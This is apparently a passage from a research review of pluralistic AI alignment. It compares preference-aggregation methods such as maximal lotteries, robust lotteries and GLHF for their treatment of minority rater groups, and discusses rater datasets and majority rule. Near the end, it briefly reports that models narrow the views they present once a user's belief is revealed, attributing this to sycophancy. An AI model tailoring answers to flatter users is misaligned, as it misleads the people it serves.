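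Developers can guard against such results by naming groups in advance and requiring an acceptable outcome for each. Robust lotteries do this with one mixture for everybody, while a method called GLHF gives different mixtures to different groups.

### Who supplies the comparisons

Rater pools vary widely in size and workload. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares the public datasets HH (released by Anthropic in 2022), PRISM, and Community Alignment, which the paper introduces.

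| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 |

The average HH rater supplied almost 1 percent of that dataset. To widen participation, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in late 2023. They included British and American samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. But every participant spoke English, and the sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

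Websites that rely on volunteers have less control over who votes. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,109 LMArena votes in the site's four most common languages. English prompts accounted for 71 percent of the votes, Polish for 13 percent and Chinese for 7 percent, although Chinese has many times more speakers than Polish.

Weighting can correct some of this. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, introduced HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 language models by 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. They recruited similar numbers for each of 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. They estimated how each group's preferences differed from the average and weighted the groups by their census shares. A group that makes up 5 percent of the population then has 5 percent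 of the weight, however many comparisons it supplied. This brings the majority in the data closer to the majority in the population, but it doesn't help people who are a minority in both.

### How much groups disagree

PRISM gave early evidence that people disagree about more than the quality of an answer. Before talking to any model, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Matching the user's values averaged 54, with ratings spread across most of the scale.

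In HUMAINE, age divided people more than politics or ethnicity did. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. These shifts don't show how lopsided the votes were, because when models are closely matched, a small change in opinion can move one of them several places.

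A person's country is a poor guide to their values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses to everyday requests. Some responses were written to reflect traditional or secular values, and others to emphasize security or self-expression. In every country, preferences centred on balanced answers, but many people leaned clearly in each direction.

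Other evidence suggests more agreement between groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports about 23,000 judgments, mostly from the United States and Britain, with ten people choosing the better action in each scenario. Raters in all the recorded demographic groups chose actions expressing a particular trait at similar rates. Groups could still have disagreed about individual scenarios, since opposite differences cancel out in an overall rate. But the result is a reason not to assume that demographic groups always differ in their preferences.

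Raters can reveal a preference only if the responses they compare differ in the relevant way. The same survey paper gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but raters can't express this preference if the model writes only secular replies. When language models wrote sets of four responses in the usual way, only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional response. Asking a model for four responses representing diverse values raised this to 60 percent.

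When an AI judge chose the responses that best matched a given value, models fine-tuned on ordinary sets of responses beat the original model only about as often as expected by chance. Models fine-tuned on the more varied sets beat it about 70 to 90 percent of the time. A representative rater pool is therefore not enough to protect a minority whose preferred answer is never among the options.

### One lottery that protects every group

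Khalaf and colleagues use an example with three models and two language groups to show how sensitive a pooled lottery is to the mix of raters. Every vote within a group splits 80 to 20, so every margin is 0.6 in one direction or the other:

| Vote | Margin among English speakers | Margin among Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 over model 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 over model 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
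| Model 1 over model 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Model 1 is the Condorcet winner among English speakers. Spanish speakers' majority preferences form a cycle, so their maximal lottery gives each model a probability of one third.

Let α be the English speakers' share of the pool. Model 1's pooled margin is 0.6(2α − 1) over model 3 and always 0.6 over model 2. If English speakers make up 51 percent of the pool, model 1 beats both rivals and gets all the probability. At 49 percent, the pooled preferences form a cycle, and models 1 and 3 each get a probability of about 0.495. This two-point drop in the English speakers' share roughly halves model 1's probability, even though no rater's preferences change.

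A robust lottery takes this uncertainty into account. Suppose group k has margin matrix M⁽ᵏ⁾ and weight w_k, and let M(w) be the weighted average of the groups' matrices. The score of a lottery p is

V(p) = min over w, min over q, of pᵀM(w)q

where w ranges over a set of plausible weights and q over all opposing lotteries. The robust lottery is the p with the highest score. In the ordinary game, the opponent chooses only a rival lottery. Here the opponent also chooses how much each group counts.

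The developer sets the range of weights with a radius ρ between 0 and 1, which is the largest share of the total weight that can move between groups. At ρ = 0 the weights are fixed, and the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. At ρ = 1 the opponent can put all the weight on one group. Since the expected margin is a weighted average of the groups' margins, its lowest value is the lowest margin of any single group, so the lottery maximizes the margin for whichever group does worst.

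Suppose 70 percent of the pool speaks English and 30 percent Spanish. Solving the example for different radii gives these lotteries, with each group's win rate measured against the rival that does best in that group:

| Radius ρ | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest win rate, English | Lowest win rate, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 47% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 43% | 34% |
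| 0.7 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 40% | 40% |

A radius of up to 0.2 doesn't help Spanish speakers, because English speakers still have at least half the weight. Above 0.2, Spanish speakers gain more than English speakers lose.

However, the extra probability goes to model 2 rather than model 3, the one Spanish speakers prefer to model 1. Model 2 is a useful defence because it beats model 3. But both groups prefer model 1 to model 2, so at full radius each group would prefer getting model 1 every time to getting the robust lottery, by 60 to 40. A lottery that improves a group's worst-case win rate is therefore not necessarily one the group prefers.

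Suppose there are only two responses, a and b. If everyone in one group prefers a and everyone in the other prefers b, full protection gives each response a probability of one half, whatever the groups' sizes. Maximin welfare does the same when both groups feel equally strongly. If the groups are not unanimous, a's probability is m₁/(m₁ + m₂), where m₁ is the margin for a in the first group and m₂ is the margin for b in the second.

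With smaller radii, the outcome depends on group size again. At ρ = 0.1, a united 51 percent majority gets its response with probability 0.55 instead of 1, but a united 90 percent majority still gets its response with probability 1. Protecting a 10 percent minority requires a radius above 0.4.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that three requirements lead to this definition. The score must agree with the ordinary game when the margins are certain, it must change continuously with the set of possible margins, and an analyst who is unsure which of two sets is correct must use the lower score. The last requirement assumes that the worst case is what matters, so a developer who would rather average over the possibilities will not find it persuasive.

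Robust lotteries keep some useful properties of maximal lotteries. Adding an inferior version of a model does not change the total probability of the other models, and a model that beats all others in every group gets all the probability. But robust lotteries violate population-consistency, one of the two conditions that lead to majority rule in the theorem by Brandl and colleagues. A lottery that is robust for each of two sets of groups may not be robust for a mixture of them.

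Khalaf and colleagues also give a formula that uses the amount of data to set a radius that covers random error in the estimated group shares. With 37,109 votes, four groups and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives a radius of about 0.02. On LMArena, that would leave English prompts with roughly 70 percent of the weight. A developer who wants to protect smaller language groups therefore has to choose a much larger radius on ethical grounds, since sampling error alone does not justify one.

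### Results on LMArena and HUMAINE

Khalaf and colleagues used LMArena votes from April to July 2025 on 23 models and grouped the votes by prompt language, the only group label available. The pooled maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A robust lottery spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

On the fifth of the votes set aside for testing, the lotteries' win rate rose with the radius ρ for the worst-served language groups and fell modestly for the best-served. The overall win rate also dropped less between the votes used to compute the lottery and the held-out votes, by about 2 percentage points at ρ = 1 compared with about 6 at ρ = 0.

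To measure disagreement, they calculated a reversal rate for each pair of models, which was between 42 and 47 percent for the five most disputed pairs. The published figures match the chance that two randomly drawn votes on a pair come from languages whose majorities favour different models. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4 received 54 English votes, with a majority for Opus 4, and 32 votes in the other three languages, each with a majority for Gemini. The chance of drawing one English vote and one vote in another language is 2 × (54/86) × (32/86), or 47 percent.

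These rates are close to the maximum possible value of 50 percent. They depend only on which model each language prefers and how many votes it has, not on the size of the majorities. They also rest on very small samples. Only five of the votes on Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4 were in Chinese. If Chinese users really preferred Opus 4 by 60 to 40, a sample of five would still show a majority for Gemini 32 percent of the time. These five pairs are also the most extreme of 253, and among that many, some large reversals would appear by chance.

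The second test used HUMAINE votes on 15 models, grouped by the rater's ethnicity. The largest group had 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. As in the first test, a larger radius spread the probability over more models and raised the win rate of the worst-served groups, while modestly lowering that of the best-served. Grouping by age might have been a harder test, since Petrova and colleagues found that ethnicity divided raters less than age or politics did.

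Both experiments choose among models that have already been trained. Training a policy this way would require a separate preference model for each group, and the policy would have to do well against every rival response by every group's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF does something similar with group rewards, but Khalaf and colleagues provide no evidence about how a language model trained on a robust lottery would behave.

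A robust lottery also draws from the same mixture for everyone. This seems wasteful when the groups are languages, because a chatbot can detect the language a user writes in and could choose a model accordingly.

### Different lotteries for different groups

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, by Jacob Brodkey, Roberto Tamez and Aaron Roth, introduces Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), a method that learns a policy whose response probabilities depend on which groups the user belongs to.

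If groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF separately for each one. But a woman over 45 belongs to at least two groups and can receive only one lottery. Learning a separate lottery for every combination of memberships would require solving up to 2ᴷ problems for K groups, or 1,024 for ten groups, with little data for most of them.

GLHF looks for one policy that works for all the groups. It measures how well the policy serves a group by the policy's exploitability, the largest average margin by which any fixed lottery could beat it among the group's members. If the exploitability is zero, no single lottery would beat the policy on average within the group. Exploitability can also be negative, because the policy can give different members of a group different responses.

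Suppose two known groups of raters split 51 to 49, and the members of each group agree with one another. NLHF always produces a, the majority's choice. All of the 49 percent would prefer b, so NLHF's exploitability for them is 1, the highest possible value. A policy that gives a to the majority and b to the minority has an exploitability of zero for both groups. The majority loses nothing under this policy because it still gets a every time.

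The training procedure keeps a lottery and a weight for each group, and repeats these steps:

- A user arrives, and the algorithm blends the lotteries of the groups that the user belongs to, using their weights.
- The user compares two responses. In the more efficient version, the blend supplies one of them.
- The algorithm shifts each of those groups' lotteries towards the winner and away from the loser.
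- It gives a group more weight if that group's own lottery would have done better than the blend.

The final policy averages the blends from every round. The KL limit applies to every lottery that a user might receive.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy satisfies this bound for every group k at once:

exploitability of group k ≤ 8√(RH/(Tp_k)) + 8RH/(Tp_k)

Here T is the number of comparisons, one per user, and p_k is the group's share of users, so Tp_k is the expected number of comparisons from that group. For m possible responses, R is m − 1 in the more efficient version and m(m − 1)/2 if the pairs are random. H depends on the KL limit, the confidence level and the logarithm of the number of groups.

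Adding groups therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly, but small groups get a weaker guarantee than large ones. A group one quarter the size has roughly twice the error. The bound also requires a lot of data. For a single prompt with four responses, six groups, 95 percent confidence and a KL limit of 0.5, a group that makes up 14 percent of users needs about 2,300 comparisons before the bound falls below 1, the largest margin possible. To guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.1, it needs nearly 200,000.

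With enough data and under the usual model of noisy choices, each group's distortion approaches the limit that NLHF achieves for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case, since group labels may carry no information about preferences. When labels are informative, the guarantee is much better. If all members of a group have the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1, the best a single lottery could achieve.

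### The coffee study

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on human ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people scored four coffees from 1 to 5. They set aside the ratings from 375 people to help choose the groups and used those from the other 3,369 for training and testing. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with low to moderate coffee expertise, people with children and people who worked from home.

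Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison, in which they chose the coffee they had rated higher. The algorithms received these choices and the group labels but not the ratings. The researchers then used ratings from people outside the training data to compare each group's average utility with the highest average a single lottery could give that group. A second study replaced the coffees with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing sixteen kinds of person.

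| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with only one group, everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probabilities, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

NLHF gave the worst-served coffee group about 78 percent of the best achievable utility, and GLHF gave it about 93 percent. Both versions of GLHF used the same learning procedure, so the difference between the first two rows comes from using the group labels.

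In the coffee study, the worst-served group did worse under NLHF than if everyone had received a random coffee. NLHF raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups. The untrained lottery did much worse in the second study, partly because two of the six answers were false and it gave them a third of the probability.

The researchers also varied how far the KL constraint let the lotteries move from equal probabilities. As they loosened it, NLHF served the population as a whole better but became worse for older people, women and people with less coffee expertise, while GLHF's worst-group distortion fell from 1.110 to 1.072. The NLHF result is direct evidence that weakening the constraint can hurt groups whose preferences differ from the majority's, though the "policy" here was a lottery over four coffees, not a language model.

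The design probably favoured GLHF. The researchers chose some groups because their preferences differed from the population's, and they had explored the coffee data before setting part of it aside. They also compared GLHF only with methods that ignore group labels, so the results don't show that it beats methods that use them. The training groups were far too small for the theoretical bound to be informative, so GLHF's good performance in the study doesn't come with a guarantee.

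### Missing labels and small groups

GLHF requires each person's group memberships, both during training and whenever the model answers a question. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, reports that PRISM includes raters' age, gender, education, ethnicity and religion, among other details, and that Community Alignment includes their country, language, age, gender and education. HH does not separate the choices of different raters.

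A chatbot could infer some of a user's group memberships from their settings, custom instructions or past conversations. But people may not want to reveal their religion or politics to get a suitable answer, and a wrong guess could give them a response meant for another group. A user with no recorded traits belongs only to the group that includes everyone, for which GLHF guarantees a good result on average but not for any particular minority.

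Someone also has to decide which groups to name. A group whose members share strong preferences but no recorded trait gets no guarantee of its own from either method.

Small groups cause different problems for the two methods. In GLHF, a small group's lottery is estimated from few comparisons, but errors in it mostly affect that group's members. A robust lottery with a large radius can let the smallest group determine what everyone receives. If that group has few votes, a few chance results can make it look badly served and move probability to a model its members don't prefer. Khalaf and colleagues reduce this risk by shrinking margins based on few votes towards zero.

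Collecting more comparisons from small groups would help both methods. Ding and colleagues study how to divide a limited budget for human labels among groups that don't overlap. They prove that if the budget can meet a minimum label accuracy for every group, then there are group weights for which maximizing weighted average accuracy can meet all the minimums.

### Minorities within groups

A group is rarely as united as the 51 and 49 percent camps in the simplest examples. Suppose 51 percent of English speakers and 51 percent of Spanish speakers prefer a to b. Response a then wins in both groups, so a robust lottery always produces it, whatever the radius. GLHF with these two groups would learn to do the same. The 49 percent of each group who prefer b would never get it, as under ordinary NLHF.

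Finer groups can help, and evidence from opinion prediction suggests that variation within groups is worth modelling. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models generate several perspectives within each demographic group instead of one. This reduced one measure of the error between the predicted spread of opinion and real survey answers by 8 to 26 percent compared with an earlier method.

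But groups shrink quickly as traits are combined. The coffee data included 759 women and 483 people aged 45 and over. If age and gender were unrelated, about 109 people would be in both groups. The main term of GLHF's error bound would then be about twice as large for them as for everyone aged 45 and over.

Preferences combine in the same way. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that one person can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at once. If each of these splits 60 to 40 and the preferences are independent, about 6 percent of people are in the minority on all three, and a model that follows the majority on each suits only about 22 percent of its users on all three.

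Overlapping groups can also hide people who are badly served. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, all of whom value response A at 1 and B at 0. One named group contains types 1 and 2, and the other contains types 2 and 3. If a policy gives A only to type 2, half of each group gets the better response, because type 2 counts towards both, and each group has a distortion of 2. But only a third of all users get A, so the distortion for the population is 3.

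Adding a named group that includes everyone would reveal this problem, and naming each type separately would solve it. Neither step helps when no recorded trait separates the people who disagree, as with the 49 percent who prefer b in both languages. Only a rule that works without group labels, such as the proportional method, could give them a share.

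## Whether the majority's response should win

NLHF counts every rater's vote equally, but it can still produce a model that never gives the response 49 percent of raters prefer. Whether that is fair depends partly on why anyone should accept a majority decision.

### The case for majority rule

The best-known argument is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. Suppose a group chooses between a and b. Each member votes for one of them or abstains, and the result is a, b or a tie. May set three conditions:

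- The result depends only on how many people vote each way, not on who they are.
- If all the voters switch sides, the result switches too.
- If the result is a tie or a win for a, and one person then changes their vote in a's favour, a wins.

Only majority rule meets all three conditions. If the votes are split equally and every voter switches sides, the count stays the same. The first condition then requires the same result, while the second requires the reverse, so only a tie satisfies both. By the third condition, one more vote for a must make a win, and further votes for a cannot undo that. A rule that let b win with 49 percent of the votes would have to give some voters extra weight or favor b.

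But May's theorem doesn't cover rules that assign probabilities, and a language model can follow such a rule. Random dictatorship also treats all voters equally and all options equally, and each extra vote for a response raises that response's probability. Equal treatment is therefore compatible with giving a 49 percent minority its response 49 percent of the time. A defender of maximal lotteries needs the further axioms about similar options and merged electorates to rule that out.

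Maura-Rivero and colleagues appeal to representation instead. They describe a Condorcet winner as a consensus choice, a view they trace to Condorcet's 1785 essay, and conclude that a method that selects it will best reflect the population's interests. "Consensus" fits the balanced political essay that beat two partisan ones with different supporters each time, but it is an odd word for a response that 51 percent of raters rank first and 49 percent rank last. Votes are also a poor measure of interests when one side cares far more than the other.

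In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) object on more political grounds that AI companies align models to constitutions they write themselves rather than to the preferences of the people the models serve. Ordinary RLHF reinforces this arrangement because computers have to exchange large amounts of data during training. EGGROLL trains a model by trying out variations of it, and each computer has to send only one number to record how well a variation did. Members of the public could therefore contribute their own computing power, questions and preferences to a single shared model.

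Someone still has to choose how to combine those numbers. Scoring each comparison as a plain win or loss results in Borda again, so Lamerton and colleagues use a different training loss, Online IPO, which targets the maximal lottery. They defend that target as the only lottery rule that satisfies Arrow's axioms. Their version outperformed the win-or-loss version in three controlled experiments, including one with cyclic preferences.

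The proposal lets a wide range of people take part in training, but a bare majority can still decide the result. Its strongest argument is that under current practice, a few employees of a company may overrule everyone else. Similarly, *When Should the Majority Rule?* accepts that democracies must protect minority rights but warns that special protections for powerful minorities can distort political competition. A developer that says it is overriding raters to protect minorities could also be protecting its own preferences.

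### When the same people always lose

Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill made the phrase "tyranny of the majority" famous in the nineteenth century. One version of the worry is that a majority may vote for something nobody should have to accept. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano responds that democracy has authority because it gives each person an equal say. The same principle of equality grounds liberal rights, he argues, so a majority that votes those rights away undermines the reason for obeying it.

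Another version concerns ordinary decisions that always go against the same people. Suppose the same 40 percent of raters disagree with the other 60 percent on each of 100 prompts. NLHF without a KL penalty settles each prompt separately, so the 40 percent lose all 100.

Suppose every prompt still splits 60 to 40, but each rater has a 60 percent chance of being in the majority on each prompt, independent of the other prompts. Nearly every rater would then win between 45 and 75 times. The pooled votes are the same in both populations, so NLHF trains the same policy. Everyone in the second population loses sometimes and has a good reason to accept the rule, whereas 40 percent of raters in the first would do no worse if they never voted.

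The political theorist Arash Abizadeh considers it a failure of equality when a persistent minority keeps losing, even though everyone has one vote. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* accepts that strict majority rule serves political equality if equality is defined by a set of formal conditions. But in Abizadeh's view, this definition overlooks "the power of numbers", and so cannot explain the inequality that members of persistent minorities face.

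Losers in a democracy can hope to persuade others and win next time. When a model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons, outvoted raters have no such chance until someone collects new ones. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) warns that fixed preferences risk locking in today's values, and proposes a jury of small reward models, one for each rater, that vote on candidate responses. Developers can update the jury over time without repeating the expensive parts of training. These updates would help a minority that grows into a majority, but a group that stays at 40 percent would keep losing if the jury decides by majority.

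### Sharing out decisions over many prompts

A minority's preferred response could instead win on some prompts. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) study a fixed set of voters who make many decisions, each time approving one or more of the options. They look for rules under which a group of α percent that agrees every time gets α percent of the decisions. For example, if a fifth of a university department works on one topic, that group should get its way on at least one in five new hires.

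One such rule, Sequential Phragmén, treats each decision as a cost that its supporters share. It picks the option that keeps the highest individual total as low as possible. With 60 voters on one side and 40 on the other, it works like this:

| Prompt | Cost per majority voter if they win | Cost per minority voter if they win | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.025 | Majority |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.025 | Minority |
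| 3 | 0.033 | 0.050 | Majority |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.050 | Tie, say majority |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.050 | Minority |

Each voter has now contributed 0.05 and the pattern repeats, so over 100 prompts the majority wins 60 and the minority 40. Everyone who asks a particular question can still get the same answer.

Chandak and colleagues tried several such rules on the Moral Machine dataset, which records people's judgments about whom a self-driving car should spare. They trained one preference model for each country and treated each model's preferences as a vote on new dilemmas. Where the countries' preferences differed enough, the resulting decisions were much fairer than those of a single model trained on equal numbers of responses from every country.

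For a chatbot, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because decisions that everyone approves count towards a group's share. If 40 of the 100 prompts are uncontroversial, a 40 percent minority has already received its 40 decisions and may lose the other 60. Developers would have to apply the guarantee only to disputed prompts. They would also need to account for how much each prompt matters, or the minority might get its way on film recommendations but not on questions about its religion.

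Keeping a running account may also be impractical for a model that handles millions of separate conversations. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask whether one fixed scoring rule can be fair over time. Each group has its own weights for an item's features, and the rule combines these weights into a single set that is used to rank every future batch of items.

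Suppose 60 percent of raters want more formal responses and 40 percent want less formal ones. Averaging their weights leaves a small positive weight on formality, and because only the order of the scores matters, the 60 percent win every comparison. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which treats each group's weights as a direction and minimizes the average squared angle to the groups. Here it lies 72 degrees from the majority's direction and 108 degrees from the minority's. If features vary equally in all directions, two directions disagree on a share of response pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The angular mean therefore agrees with the majority on 60 percent of comparisons and with the minority on 40 percent.

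They prove that the angular mean gives every group at least its proportional share in the long run, under that assumption about features. But in the formality example, a direction 72 degrees from "more formal" has a weight of only 0.31 on formality and 0.95 on something else, such as length, that neither group cares about, so the minority gets its share because the rule gives little weight to the feature in dispute. Also, the guarantee is for all the pairs in a ranking, whereas a chatbot usually shows only the top response.

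On the three real datasets that Baharav and colleagues tested, people's preferences were similar enough that every rule they tried was proportional. The angular mean did clearly better than averaging only after they selected subsets with more disagreement. Persistent minorities are a problem where opinions are sharply opposed, and it is still unclear how often that happens on the questions people ask chatbots.

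### Three meanings of pluralism

People who call a method pluralistic may have different goals in mind. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, either as a set or combined in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.
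- A steerable model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

A maximal lottery clearly fails the distributional test in a close two-way vote. It passes when everyone agrees, or by coincidence, as in the three-way cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla. The proportional methods come much closer to passing.

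But matching a population's answers overall doesn't guarantee that each group gets what it wants. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equal groups, in which 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups' answers still matches the population's even split. Sorensen and colleagues add that a model designed to match a population would repeat common harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

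Steerability is compatible with a maximal lottery, since each prompt has its own vote and a prompt can request a particular perspective. But if someone asks for the view of a religion to which 3 percent of raters belong, the other 97 percent decide which response wins, and they may prefer a familiar stereotype to an accurate account. Raters who belong to the religion or know it well would be better judges of whether the response is faithful.

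The result of the Overton test depends on the candidate responses. If they are all one-sided, a single draw from the lottery presents one view, however many answers the lottery mixes. But a candidate that presents several views can also win the vote.

### Whether an answer with several views can win

Suppose a share s of raters, above one half, is on side A of a dispute and the rest are on side B. Each side has its own answer, and a third answer presents both views. Assume that everyone prefers the third answer to the one from the opposing side. It then beats B's answer easily. To beat A's answer it needs help from A's own supporters. If a share f of them prefers it to their side's answer, it gets 1 − s + sf of the votes and wins if

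f > (s − ½)/s

| Size of the majority | Share of the majority that must prefer the answer with both views |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 90% | 44% |

So in a close dispute, if even a few people on the larger side are fair-minded, NLHF would give the answer with both views a probability of 1. There were no such people in the earlier example where A's essay always won.

The best evidence on how people judge these answers comes from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans and covered 20 disputed policy issues, with prompts adapted from Reddit posts. For each prompt, GPT 5.4 wrote an answer from each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph. Participants stated their position on an issue and rated one randomly chosen answer. The researchers converted the ratings to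 a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |

If we treat these ratings as utilities that are comparable across raters, a one-sided answer has higher average approval than the balanced one only when its side makes up more than about 78 percent of raters. So on typical issues of this kind, a utilitarian would choose the balanced answer even when a fairly large majority prefers a one-sided answer.

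A head-to-head vote could turn out differently. Average ratings of the balanced answer and of the answer from a person's own side differ by 0.06, about a quarter of one step on the five-point scale. It is therefore plausible that at least 2 percent of the majority would choose the balanced answer, and 17 percent may well do so. But no participant rated two answers on the same issue, so the study cannot show how many would.

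On some issues, people approved of the balanced answer less than their own side's. Conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower on abortion, and liberals' was 14 percent lower on police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". If most of a majority feels that way, the one-sided answer wins.

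Raters also cannot choose an answer they are not shown, which is one reason to use the more varied sets of candidates that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* recommends. Current models combine views to some extent. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake et al., 2024) found that alignment makes a model's answers vary less, but that each answer is longer and covers what several of the original model's answers would have said. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model specifically to cover several views in one answer.

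In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues had 1,208 Americans assess eight models on 60 questions. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, well below the score of 1 that would mean a model represented every viewpoint. Stray and colleagues point out that adding views to an answer can only raise such a score, although an extra view may annoy some readers and bore the rest. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study that tested Overton pluralism for particular countries or demographic subgroups, so there is little evidence about whether minorities recognize their own views in these answers.

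Some requests need a single answer. An AI agent booking a restaurant for a group has to pick one, and a user who wants a yes or no will not be satisfied with an essay.

### Questions of fact and safety

On factual questions, outvoting a minority is not unfair to it, and the case for majority rule is that the majority may be right. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60 percent chance of choosing the accurate answer, the majority chooses it about 98 percent of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. The argument fails when raters share a misconception, because adding raters then makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Checking the answer against evidence or asking experts is better than majority or proportional voting.

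Sorensen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Under both definitions, popularity can substitute for evidence, so a widespread false belief about vaccines might qualify as reasonable. Presenting it alongside the accurate answer would create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models have trouble with this.

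Many disputes combine facts and values. Stray and colleagues, for example, asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. A developer could use evidence to settle whether the climate is changing and leave the question of carbon taxes to a vote or a balanced answer.

Safety limits need separate treatment because the people at risk may be a small minority. If 95 percent of raters prefer a recipe without an allergy warning because it is shorter, the vote doesn't measure the danger to the other 5 percent. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose applying hard limits on safety, legality and privacy before any optimization. They would have the model ask for clarification or decline to answer when intent or facts are unclear. The model would present several positions, adapt to the context or refer the matter to a participatory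 process only when people have stable disagreements about values.

This order seems right, but someone has to decide which questions belong in which category. That gives developers back much of the power that Lamerton and colleagues want to take from them. Publishing the categories and letting outsiders challenge them would reduce the problem, and voting on every safety question would be worse.

### Giving different people different answers

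Majority rule is easiest to defend when a group can have only one outcome, as when a town decides whether to build a bridge. But a chatbot can often give two people different answers, so neither has to accept the answer the other prefers. GLHF does this for named groups, and personalization does it for individuals.

Companies may have little interest in doing this well. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* whether competition could force them to. In their model, providers with aims of their own, such as a drug maker that wants doctors to prescribe its products, each commit to a way of conversing. Each user then picks the provider that serves them best. The main condition is that each provider's interests separate into a part for each user, and that every user's interests are roughly a weighted sum, with no negative weights,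 of the providers' parts for that user.

If providers can tailor their behaviour to each user, every equilibrium then gives every user nearly the benefit of a perfectly aligned model that knows what all the providers know. If each provider must treat everyone alike, the same condition allows equilibria in which users learn almost nothing, because a provider may withhold information from everybody if it dislikes what some users would do with it. The result assumes that users can tell which provider is best for them, which is doubtful when they go to a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

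Personalization also has drawbacks that approval ratings may not reflect. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover a narrower range of views once a user's belief is revealed, which it attributes to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Stray and colleagues would rather have one source that everyone trusts than have antagonistic groups each trust their own. Models can produce stereotypes if they adapt to a group label, and GLHF's privacy problem gets worse if they adapt to each person instead.

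On political questions, the benefit may not outweigh these drawbacks. In the approval table, replacing the opposing side's answer with the balanced one raises approval by 0.21 on either side. Replacing the balanced answer with one from the person's own side adds only 0.06. About three-quarters of the possible gain is therefore available without knowing anything about the user. Matters of taste are different, since one person's preference for short, informal answers doesn't harm anyone else, and a compromise between short and long may please neither side.
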